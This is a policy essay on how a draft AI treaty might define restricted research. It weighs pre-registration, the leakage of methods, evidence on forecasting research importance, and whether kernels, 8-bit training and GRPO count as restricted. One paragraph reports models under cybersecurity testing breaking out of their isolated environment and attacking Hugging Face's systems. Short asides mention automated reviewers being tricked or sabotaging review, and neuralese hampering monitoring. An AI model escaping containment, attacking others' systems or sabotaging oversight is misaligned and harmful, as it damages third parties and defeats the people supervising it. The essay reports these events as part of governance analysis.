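Pre-registration would mainly prevent people from doing restricted research by accident, but it would also make it harder to claim ignorance. If a company did restricted research anyway, either the reviewers had misclassified its plan or the company had evaded registration, itself a flagrant violation. American review boards already examine plans for experiments on human subjects, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials. Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research much faster than these reviews. The main weakness is that reviewers have to predict what the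 research will lead to, which Scher calls inherently difficult.

Reviewers of a finished paper have better evidence, but by then the method exists. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets U.S. agencies block publication of a patent application for national security reasons, and even forbid inventors to use their own inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography-related patents, according to Scher and colleagues. Patent applicants bring their work to the government, but computer scientists sometimes develop theirs in public code repositories, so a method could be public before a reviewer saw the paper. Scher and colleagues accept that this practice would have to change for high-risk work.

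MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, call on policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based protocols for AI research. They are responding to a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not released these models, so rules about product release would not have prevented the attack.

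A protocol written in response to that failure would govern how researchers isolate and monitor a model during a test. It wouldn't restrict a team that discovered a far more efficient training method in a secure laboratory. But if the protocol required approval before an experiment, reviewers could also learn from the application what the team was trying to discover.

### Knowing in advance what is lawful

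If officials judge research only after they see it, researchers can't know beforehand whether it is allowed. This is a serious objection to a rule whose penalties, as Scher says, could plausibly include prison. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the U.S. legal framework, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but warns that requiring approval may raise issues of procedural due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. The study also argues that a flexible agency must be fast.

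Supporters of review can reply that researchers could ask before they start. Paragraph 5 and pre-registration would both allow this, and a written answer is more useful than a private guess about what "dramatically" means in Article VIII. But clearance for a plan doesn't settle what happens if the results are surprising or the division later moves the boundary. A project cleared in March could be prohibited in June. A fair law would have to apply new boundaries only to future work and protect anyone who promptly reported an unexpected discovery.

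Plan A seems to carry less risk of punishment, because companies could generally keep researching a method until governments banned it. Their risk would be mostly financial, since a company could spend a year on a new design and then lose the right to use it.

### Spreading the methods under review

Reviewers can't judge a method without seeing it, and anyone who sees it may be able to reproduce it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates what share of algorithmic progress would leak under three levels of secrecy. The last column of the table shows what those shares could mean for a secret project if methods improve 81-fold (threefold a year for four years) and the shares apply on a logarithmic scale.

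| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Gain for a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% | 19x |
| Researchers work at secure sites but can leave, and auditors send out redacted reports | 47% | 8x |
| Researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with outsiders | 14% | 2x |

The plan's authors say they are not security experts, and a slowdown would presumably keep methods from improving 81-fold in four years. The estimates still suggest that opening research to the public would help secret projects much more than keeping it at secure sites would. Even at secure sites, researchers can memorize many algorithms and take them home.

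The treaty would keep methods from the public by banning the publication of prohibited research and sending controlled research to the division. But every member country would have a representative in the division, so reviewers from dozens of countries could learn a method that one country wanted to contain.

Forethought raises a further problem for Plan A. The banned methods would accumulate in public, so a country that broke the agreement could gain a large advantage almost at once by implementing all of them. Public algorithms would also help China catch up with the United States. Cotra acknowledges that transparency would require governments to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and would require the United States to sacrifice much of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, even though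 it would give the public less reason to trust AI systems.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* replies that poor regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, and that openness would improve regulation. It also argues that companies would have less reason to look for better algorithms if they had to share them. A company might not bother to develop neuralese, for example, if competitors would benefit immediately and its own models would become harder to monitor.

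This seems plausible for expensive research that is worth doing only if it gives a company a lead. It works less well for researchers who already publish their methods. Google published the transformer, for example, and university researchers gain from publication. In *Plan A*, a post on further work, Larsen (2026), one of the plan's authors, suggests a variant that would limit capability mainly through compute instead of algorithms. Larsen presents this as a possible answer to Forethought's concern and thinks it would be easier to enforce. The variant would also leave reviewers with fewer methods to judge.

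### Captured or overwhelmed reviewers

Officials who review secret research need advice from people who understand it, and most of those people work for the companies under review. Competitors could help, since they have a reason to expose one another's reckless behavior, but they also share an interest in avoiding industry-wide regulation. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that public access would reduce this dependence. Independent researchers could check the evidence, and courts could judge whether a regulator was biased or a company was complaining without good reason.

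Public access could also discourage companies from doing safety research that would make them look bad, such as tests for misbehavior, a risk acknowledged in the plan. Larsen lists designing a regulator that "won't get captured" among the problems that need more work. Under the treaty, the United States or China could also protect its own companies by vetoing a permanent ban on a method in which those companies were ahead.

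The workload might be manageable if people did all the research. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. Suppose 20,000 of them each registered five plans a year, and each plan took a reviewer two hours. Review would take 200,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 100 reviewers.

But Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If they produced a hundred times as many plans, the same standard of review would require 10,000 people. Automated reviewers could handle that volume, as long as nobody could trick them and they did not sabotage the process. But they would need instructions about what to restrict, and to write those, officials would have to produce in advance much of the definition that supporters of case-by-case review hoped to avoid.

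## Whether an idea's importance can be seen when it is published

A topic list has to describe important research before it exists, and so would an automated reviewer's instructions. The main argument against any definition based on content is that nobody can do this, because even specialists can't tell which new ideas will matter.

If that is true, a topic list will omit some methods that turn out to advance capabilities, an effect test will produce a result too late, and reviewers who wait for the finished paper will still have to guess how others will use it.

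More expertise might not help reviewers predict a method's importance. Its importance depends on how much compute people later have, which other methods they combine it with, and what they decide to build. None of these facts exist when the paper comes out, so no reviewer could know them. A government that accepted this argument would limit compute or license companies instead of sorting research by content.

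### What readers saw in the transformer

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues presented the transformer as a better way to translate. Their main results are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Their larger model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above any earlier system, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Another version, with little tuning, came close to the best programs for working out the grammar of English sentences. They planned to try the design on images, audio and video, but didn't discuss a general-purpose system that could write essays or software.

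NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted "Attention Is All You Need", published three anonymous reviews of the paper. One reviewer called the work "already the talk of the community", reported that many people were trying to replicate it, and expected it to affect language processing almost immediately, but thought none of the underlying techniques were "strikingly novel in themselves". Another asked for significance tests and for evidence on long sentences. The third summarized the paper as an approach to machine translation. None of them discussed what might happen if someone trained a much larger transformer.

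These reviews are evidence that an idea's importance can be at least partly seen early. Specialists saw within about six months that the transformer mattered for their own field, but they missed how widely it would apply. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design in 2018, but it became obvious only with GPT-3, in 2020, that one very large transformer could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

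An effect test could also have classified the paper as capability-advancing from its own figures. The best earlier English–German system, a combination of several models, took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller transformer scored higher with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a twentieth as much. But on English–French, the same small transformer scored lower than every competing system in the paper's results for that pair. A regulator who tested only the small model would have reached opposite conclusions for the two language pairs.

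### Ideas that waited or moved between fields

Byte-pair encoding is a better example for the pessimists. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data. The method finds the most common pair of neighboring bytes in a file, replaces it everywhere with a single unused byte, and repeats.

Twenty-one years later, *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted byte pair encoding to handle rare words in translation. Translation systems then typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and relied on a dictionary for the rest. The adapted method starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a longer unit. From the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns the units "low" and "er", which can be combined to spell "lower", a word not in the original list.

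The improvement was modest, at up to 1.1 BLEU for English–German and 1.3 for English–Russian. A cruder scheme, which kept common words whole and cut the rest into pairs of letters, did equally well on English–German with single models and better when Sennrich and colleagues combined eight of them (25.3 against 24.7). Barnett estimates that their experiments took 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a quarter of the total for the transformer paper. Those results gave little reason to predict that nearly every large language model would come to use some version of the technique. The idea came from data compression in 1994, so a law restricting it at its origin would have had to cover that field.

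But missing it might not have weakened a halt very much, because a widely used idea can still contribute little to the progress a halt is meant to limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate, which it describes as highly uncertain, that better ways of splitting text improved efficiency by 1.68x. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that is about half a year of progress.

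Mixture of experts took longer still, and its history best supports the claim that importance depends on later events. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton described a system in which one network determines which of several small networks to rely on for each input, and tested it on telling vowels apart. In early 2017, Shazeer, Hinton, Dean and others put layers of this kind, with up to thousands of experts, into LSTM-based models for language modeling and translation.

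Later that year, Vaswani and colleagues listed the new version as one of the transformer's competitors. It had scored 26.03 on English–German with 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP, while the larger transformer scored 28.4 with 2.3 × 10^19. A reasonable reader would have concluded that mixture of experts had lost, even though the two ideas work well together. DeepSeek-V3, released 33 years after the vowel experiments, is a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers. Shazeer co-wrote both 2017 papers, so he was probably in the best position to foresee the combination. A regulator reading the 1991 paper could not have foreseen it, since the design helps mainly in models far too large for anyone to have trained then.

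Knowledge distillation trains a small network to copy a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it in a 2015 paper that built on earlier work on compressing models. The small network learns to match the probability that the large one gives to each possible answer. These probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone. In the paper's example, a model is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, and far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Hinton and his colleagues wanted speech recognition and similar systems to need less computing power. Within ten years, developers were routinely using the method to make small language models from large ones.

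According to a widely repeated account, NIPS rejected the distillation paper in 2014. The story is weak evidence that experts can't recognize a good idea, although people tell it as proof. The conference didn't publish reviews of rejected papers, so it is unclear whether the reviewers missed the idea's importance or objected to something else, such as its similarity to the earlier work.

People can also overestimate an idea when it is published. At the same 2017 conference as the transformer, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton presented capsule networks, an image-recognition design in which small groups of artificial neurons represent an object's properties, such as its position. The networks did very well on handwritten digits, especially overlapping ones, and Hinton's reputation helped to win them newspaper coverage before the conference opened. They have since had little influence on frontier models.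 Someone listing dangerous methods that winter might well have included capsule networks, and might have treated the transformer as only a translation method.

Late recognition is common enough in science that bibliometricians have a name, "sleeping beauties", for papers that receive it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, examined the citations of 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to those in its peak year, then measured how far the actual curve stayed below the line. They found a continuous range of delays, with no clear border between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the late successes became important outside their original field, as byte-pair encoding did. However, citations measure attention, and a paper can be highly cited without making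 any model more efficient.

### Experiments on prediction

It is easy to pick historical examples like these to suit an argument, and whoever picks them already knows how the ideas turned out. Several recent experiments avoid this problem by having people or language models judge ideas without seeing the results.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a forecaster built on GPT-4.1 could predict which of two competing methods would perform better. Each pair of methods came from a single conference paper that compared them on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. The forecaster was given a description of each method, without results. Every test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

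Twenty-five researchers in language processing made predictions for 45 of the pairs, on topics such as reasoning and long documents. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Wen's group compared their majority votes with the predictions of a version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers. The last column of the table, calculated from the number of pairs, shows how uncertain the results are because of the small samples.

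| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterward | 45 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Tuned model | 45 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Tuned model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 47% to 78% |
| Tuned model, full test | 1,585 | 77% | 75% to 79% |

The experts did no better than chance, although 45 pairs are too few to rule out modest skill. They also didn't share much of an intuition. On average, an expert agreed with the group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people guessing at random.

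The full test is more encouraging for a regulator. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, so the record of past results must contain patterns that help to predict new ones. Wen and colleagues checked whether the model was just favoring newer, longer or more mathematical ideas and found only slight biases. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, using models with only 8 billion weights, which a government could easily afford to run.

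All of this concerns which method wins on a few benchmarks, a much narrower question than how important an idea is. Someone who could perfectly predict benchmark results in 2017 would have known that the transformer would beat its rivals at translation, but not that the same design would later be used to write software.

High accuracy on pairs can also give a false impression of how well a forecaster would screen a whole field, where important papers are rare. Suppose that 10 papers out of 1,000 are important, and that officials classify both important and unimportant papers correctly 77% of the time. They would catch about 8 of the 10 and also restrict about 228 harmless papers, so 97% of the papers they restricted would be harmless. (Nobody has shown that 77% on pairs would carry over to single papers.)

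Officials applying a rule would also need to agree with one another, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) suggests this would be hard. In the study, experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for strongly felt judgments made after discussion, and to 77% in the final set of 92 pairs of proposals, which included only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

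Some of the disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from someone misreading the proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for a considered opinion. A real review board would presumably take longer, but it would also have to rule on the borderline cases that the filter removed.

Language models did worse at matching the researchers' preferences. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the final labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. Baig and colleagues could distinguish only one model's score from chance. Even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. The labels are opinions about proposals nobody has carried out, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is wrong about the research.

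*TastyBench* used citations instead of opinions to measure a paper's value. Language models read summaries of 38 papers on reinforcement learning and predicted which would collect citations fastest. They did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of value. Early citations would also miss "sleeping beauties", papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited.

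Broad directions seem easier to foresee than specific approaches. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers that people published in those areas in 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. If human drafters have the same strengths and weaknesses, they could list the right fields but not the right approaches within them. A list of fields would have to be broad, so it would also restrict the harmless work in those fields.

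### Catching an idea after publication

Supporters of a content-based rule can reply that officials don't have to foresee every breakthrough. The rule could still apply to an idea when a developer adopts it or tests it at a larger scale. By then, officials would have results by which to judge it.

The record supports this reply better than the famous stories of overlooked ideas suggest. In the MIT reconstruction, the transformer and the 2022 rule for balancing network size and data account for most of the progress, and neither went unnoticed for long. The original transformer paper reported how much compute training took. Hoffmann and colleagues presented the 2022 rule as a better way to use a fixed amount of training compute, so its relevance to frontier models was clear from the first page. The ideas that readers overlooked for decades, such as byte-pair encoding and mixture of experts,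 have much smaller estimated gains.

Officials also tend to have more than one chance to notice an idea. Barnett points out that the evidence that a method still helps at scale is often spread over several later papers. Mixture of experts was scaled up at least twice, with LSTMs in 2017 and then with transformers, before DeepSeek-V3 used it. A rule that missed the vowel experiments could still have restricted either of these later efforts.

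In practice, researchers rely more on testing than on foresight. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently people and models choose experiments when they can learn from each result. In eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, the participant described an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the participant used the result to design the next one. The baseline was the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the baseline's compute efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models can therefore find good methods by trial, even though models of the same generation struggle to guess which proposals experts prefer.

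This result also shows a limit of the reply, because much trial and error can take place before the scale-up that officials are waiting for. Each attempt used at most 40 hours on one H100, or about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If AI systems do more of the testing, the time between a paper and its use in a large model could become much shorter than the year between the transformer and the first GPT.

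The reply also means not restricting discovery, so, like a ban on adoption by licensed companies, it does little about developers outside the officials' reach. Officials would also have to be willing to act on the evidence. In December 2017, that would have meant restricting a popular translation method that had harmed nobody.

A forecasting experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would collect every machine learning paper posted in one month. Experts and language models would mark the 10% of papers they thought most likely to raise capability, and estimate each method's gain at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Three years later, researchers would measure the gains of the methods developers had adopted and work out what share, on a logarithmic scale, came from the marked papers. A share of about 10% would mean that the selection was no better than chance. At 80%, a line based on content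 would be useful even though it missed some papers.

A faster version could use language models trained only on text from before 2017 and ask them about papers from that year, since human experts already know how the transformer turned out. To test the reply, researchers could take Barnett's 36 innovations and measure the time from the first published sign of a substantial gain to the first large model that used the method. Officials could wait for results if that time was usually a year or more, but they would have to decide from the paper if it was usually a few weeks.

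## Whether faster software and low-precision arithmetic count

Anyone with the right chip can check whether a faster program works by timing it on the day it appears. Deciding whether such work counts as capability research is harder, because a program that trains a model in half the time can produce the same model, from the same data, with the same number of operations.

Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do thousands of calculations at once. A kernel is a program that carries out one step of a model's arithmetic on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. It loads numbers from the chip's main memory, calculates with them and writes the result back. Engineers can write kernels by hand or have a compiler generate them by translating ordinary code into instructions for the chip. A compiler can also merge several simple steps into one kernel, so that the chip loads the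 numbers from memory once instead of several times.

A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory per number and can double the chip's speed, but makes each number less exact.

### FlashAttention: the same answer with less traffic

Attention is the step in which a transformer relates all the tokens of a passage to one another. For a passage of N tokens, it produces an N × N table of scores. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued in *FlashAttention* that GPUs spent most of this step moving the table around. Nvidia's A100 chip has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory, plus 192 kilobytes of working memory beside each of its 108 processors. The working memory is roughly ten times as fast.

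A standard kernel writes the whole table to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights, and reads them again to calculate the result. FlashAttention avoids these trips:

1. It cuts the inputs into blocks that fit in the working memory.
2. It loads a block and calculates that part of the table there.
3. For each row, it updates the largest score so far and a running sum.
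4. It uses these two figures to rescale the partial result, adds the new block's contribution and discards the scores.
5. It repeats this for the remaining blocks.

Each weight depends on the sum of its entire row, so the standard kernel builds the full table first. The rescaling in step 4 corrects the earlier partial results whenever the sum changes, so the final answer is mathematically the same. Training uses the table again to work out how to adjust the model, and FlashAttention recalculates it instead of storing it.

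FlashAttention's recalculation raised the arithmetic on a GPT-2 model from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, which makes it slightly worse when measured in FLOP. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Training a small GPT-2 with FlashAttention took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 and 9.5 days for two widely used implementations, and all three models predicted text equally well.

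### ZeRO: one copy instead of 64

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reduced a different kind of waste, the memory used to store the same numbers on every chip. In the simplest way to train a model with 7.5 billion weights on 64 chips, every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. Each weight then takes up 16 bytes on every chip: 2 for the weight, 2 for its latest correction and 12 for the optimizer's records. The total is 120 gigabytes per chip, but the chips of the time held at most 32.

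ZeRO splits this material among the chips in three stages. If each chip keeps 1/64 of the optimizer's records, it needs 31.4 gigabytes. Splitting the corrections as well reduces that to 16.6, and splitting the weights reduces it to 1.9. In the last stage, the chips must fetch weights from one another, which increases communication by 50%. The training method doesn't change. With the first two stages and some other memory savings, Rajbhandari and colleagues' system trained a model of 100 billion weights on 400 chips more than ten times as fast as the best earlier system.

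### DeepSeek-V3: 8-bit training

Unlike FlashAttention and ZeRO, 8-bit training changes the numbers a model computes. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so software scales each grid of numbers until the largest one fits. A single unusually large number can then make many small ones round to zero. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only its own group. Their chips also kept only about 14 bits when adding 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. The engineers therefore moved the partial sums into a 32-bit format after every 128 terms. They kept attention, a master copy of the weights and some other sensitive parts in higher precision.

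In theory, 8-bit training doubles the speed of the main calculations. In trial runs at two scales, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) is more skeptical of 8-bit training in general and argues that new schemes need rigorous checks, because they might match 16-bit training only on familiar designs and settings.

### The same FLOP on half the chips

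The time a training run takes is

T = F / (n × p × u)

where F is the total FLOP, n is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed and u is utilization, the share of that speed the software actually achieves. A better network design lowers the F needed for a given capability. A better kernel raises u and leaves F alone.

The table compares a run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s with 16-bit numbers before and after new kernels double utilization, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

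| Measure | 25% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Days on 1,000 chips | 47 | 23 |
| Chips needed to finish in 47 days | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |

The new kernels make no difference under a cap on operations, because they leave the first row unchanged. Their compute-equivalent gain, measured in FLOP, is exactly 1, so an effect test in FLOP would exempt them even if they had raised utilization tenfold. Under an effect test in dollars or chip-hours, their gain would be 2.

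Developing such software may also take few operations. Barnett lists ZeRO among the innovations that needed negligible FLOP. However, its developers used chips with the combined speed of about 50 H100s, three times what the draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility.

### What counts as one operation

Low precision creates a separate problem for a cap on FLOP, because an 8-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one. If a law counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer could double the number of operations in a lawful run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. If DeepSeek's results hold generally, the switch would cause almost no loss of quality.

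Scher and colleagues close this gap in their draft treaty by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the format used, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 8-bit operations therefore counts as 10^24, and a run of 10^24 32-bit operations would count as about 2 × 10^24.

Their measure of hardware, by contrast, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so an H100 has about the same rating in 8-bit and 16-bit formats even though it does twice as many operations per second in 8 bits. This is reasonable for comparing chips, but as software improves, a cluster within the treaty's hardware limit can reach the training limit sooner. The draft estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit training at 50% utilization. With 16-bit numbers and 25% utilization, the same chips would need eight years.

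A law also has to specify whether repeated computation counts. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a common memory-saving technique, which recalculates intermediate results, adds 33% more computation. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token leaves this out, whereas the treaty counts the operations a chip actually performs. A run that is just under the ban's limit by the usual estimate could therefore be well over it by the treaty's count.

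### Ordinary engineering, or a way around hardware limits

People who would exempt this work can point out that it isn't specific to AI, let alone to frontier AI. Databases and image processing already used the approach behind FlashAttention, as Dao and colleagues acknowledge, and programmers of games and scientific simulations also try to keep a GPU from waiting for its memory. The work also benefits science. *ScaleFold* (2024) used a kernel based on FlashAttention to speed up the training of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Flashlight* (2025) describes a compiler that automatically generates attention kernels, both for language models and for the kind of attention AlphaFold uses. A law against faster attention kernels would restrict both projects.

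The gains also have a limit, since no kernel can push a chip past its peak speed, while nobody knows of a comparable limit for network designs. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports 72% utilization when training mid-sized language models on A100s, which leaves room for a further speedup of at most 1.4 times. Much of the later work on kernels adapts them to new chips, and a treaty that froze chip design would end the gains from that work.

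The argument for covering this work is that a cap of 16 unmonitored chips is supposed to keep people from secretly training anything dangerous, and faster software and low-precision arithmetic let those chips do more. If each chip holds its own copy of the training state, an 80-gigabyte H100 has room for a model of about 5 billion weights. If 16 of them split the state with ZeRO, they have room for about 80 billion, before allowing for intermediate results. Scher and colleagues would ban more efficient chips because such chips make a data center easier to hide. A kernel that halves the number of chips needed has a similar effect, and people can download it for chips they already have.

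DeepSeek is the best real example of hardware restrictions leading to more efficient software. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 whose links to neighboring chips were slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. Regulations also limited its cluster to just over 2,000 chips, although the network could have supported 16,384. The engineers responded by writing software that let the chips communicate and calculate at the same time, and they limited each token to four machines to reduce traffic. DeepSeek would presumably have wanted efficient software anyway, so the restrictions weren't the only reason for this work.

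FlashAttention also made it practical to train a more capable model, though it didn't make any given model more capable. Dao and colleagues used it to train a small GPT-2 on long passages in less time than the faster of the two older implementations needed for passages a quarter as long. The resulting model predicted text better.

Exact kernels look less dangerous to a halt than new architectures do, because their gains run out. But the first few doublings in speed could still matter a great deal to someone with a small cluster.

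### AI systems that write kernels

Writing a fast kernel used to take experts months, which would have limited how much of this work could be done during a halt. Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A regulator could reasonably record either figure.

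Later results are larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and that Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, sped up models of the forces between atoms by about 4x. The system has been generally available since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

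In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave an agent at Nvidia the harder task of speeding up attention on the company's B200 chips. Experts had already spent months on the leading kernels. The agent ran for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. Its final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, though in some tests on shorter passages the difference was within the noise. The agent then adapted the kernel to another form of attention in about 30 minutes.

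Results on other tasks are uneven. *AdaExplore* (2026) produced a kernel for a simple normalization step that ran 1.75 times as fast as an expert's, but its best attention kernel was 6.5 times slower than the expert's. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), agents working with human guidance beat standard kernels by factors of 1.12 to 29.68, and fully autonomous agents did worse. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tested five models and found that expert design advice raised their average performance score from 1.46 to 1.95. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) warns that gains measured on a few input sizes shrink in real use, so some published speedups may be inflated.

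Even so, these systems make it hard to regulate kernel work by restricting who does it. Chen and colleagues used a general coding agent with no kernel-specific changes, so a customer of an AI company could attempt the same. The draft treaty would let existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through their own work. But by March 2026, Chen and colleagues' agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had written attention kernels slightly faster than the best ones written by experts.

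### Where the draft treaty would put this work

The chip clauses of Article VIII cover fabrication and design, so they don't apply to software. For example, DeepSeek used software to scale its 8-bit numbers in small groups, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips support a similar method in hardware. The treaty would restrict designing the Blackwell feature because that counts as designing a more efficient chip, but the chip clauses wouldn't cover DeepSeek's version.

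Clause (a) restricts training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose AI. FlashAttention, ZeRO and 8-bit training are exempt if "resources" means FLOP, but if it means chips and time, a threefold speedup might well count as dramatic. Clause (b) covers methods optimized to evade the thresholds in Article IV, which are limits on FLOP. The limit of 16 chips is in Article V, so software designed to get the most out of 16 chips falls outside the wording of clause (b). Officials could still restrict it under the opening sentence of Article VIII, which covers research that undermines verification. Drafters could settle most of this by defining resources as chip-hours on a named chip and adding Article V to clause (b).

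An effect test based on chip-hours suits exact kernels unusually well. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same chip, check that the outputs agree apart from rounding, and get an answer in minutes without training a model. They would need to time a whole training step, because the measured gain from the same kernel could be 23% or 1% depending on what is timed. They still can't run the test until someone has written the kernel, but slow discovery matters less when an agent can produce 40 versions in a week.

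Low precision is different because showing that it works requires training. DeepSeek's larger trial trained a model similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion weights per token, on about a trillion tokens. This took roughly 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times the treaty's monitoring threshold, so a compute ceiling would have covered it. By Barnett's estimate, all the published FlashAttention experiments together took only 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A topic list could also name training below a certain number of bits, which is much easier to recognize than "efficiency research".

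Drafters can account for faster exact kernels without restricting research by setting the hardware limit as if the software were already perfect. At full utilization in 8 bits, 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in one year instead of two. Scher and colleagues suggest the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would bring the time back to two years.

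## Whether reinforcement learning, post-training and inference-time methods count

A limit of eight chips makes it hard to pre-train a powerful model in secret, but it does much less to stop people from improving a model they already have. Anyone can download the weights of a capable open model, and many ways of making it more capable cost far less than its pre-training did.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights. Fine-tuning continues training on a fairly small set of examples, such as a few thousand worked solutions. Reinforcement learning is easiest when software can check the model's results, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as examples.

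Inference-time methods improve a model's answers without changing its weights. One method is to let the model reason for longer. Another is to have it answer the same question many times, then use software to pick the most common answer or the one a checker rates highest. A third is to connect the model to tools through a program that passes its requests to a calculator or search engine and returns the results.

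### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek's first reasoning models. The company introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. The standard algorithm of the time, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without that network by comparing the model's answers with one another:

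1. The model writes a group of answers to one question (64 in the 2024 paper).
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.
4. The training process makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, in proportion to the result of step 3.

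The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes it for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Step 3 gives answer i, with reward r_i, the score

A_i = (r_i − average) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. The table shows every possible result for a group of four.

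| Right answers | Average reward | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
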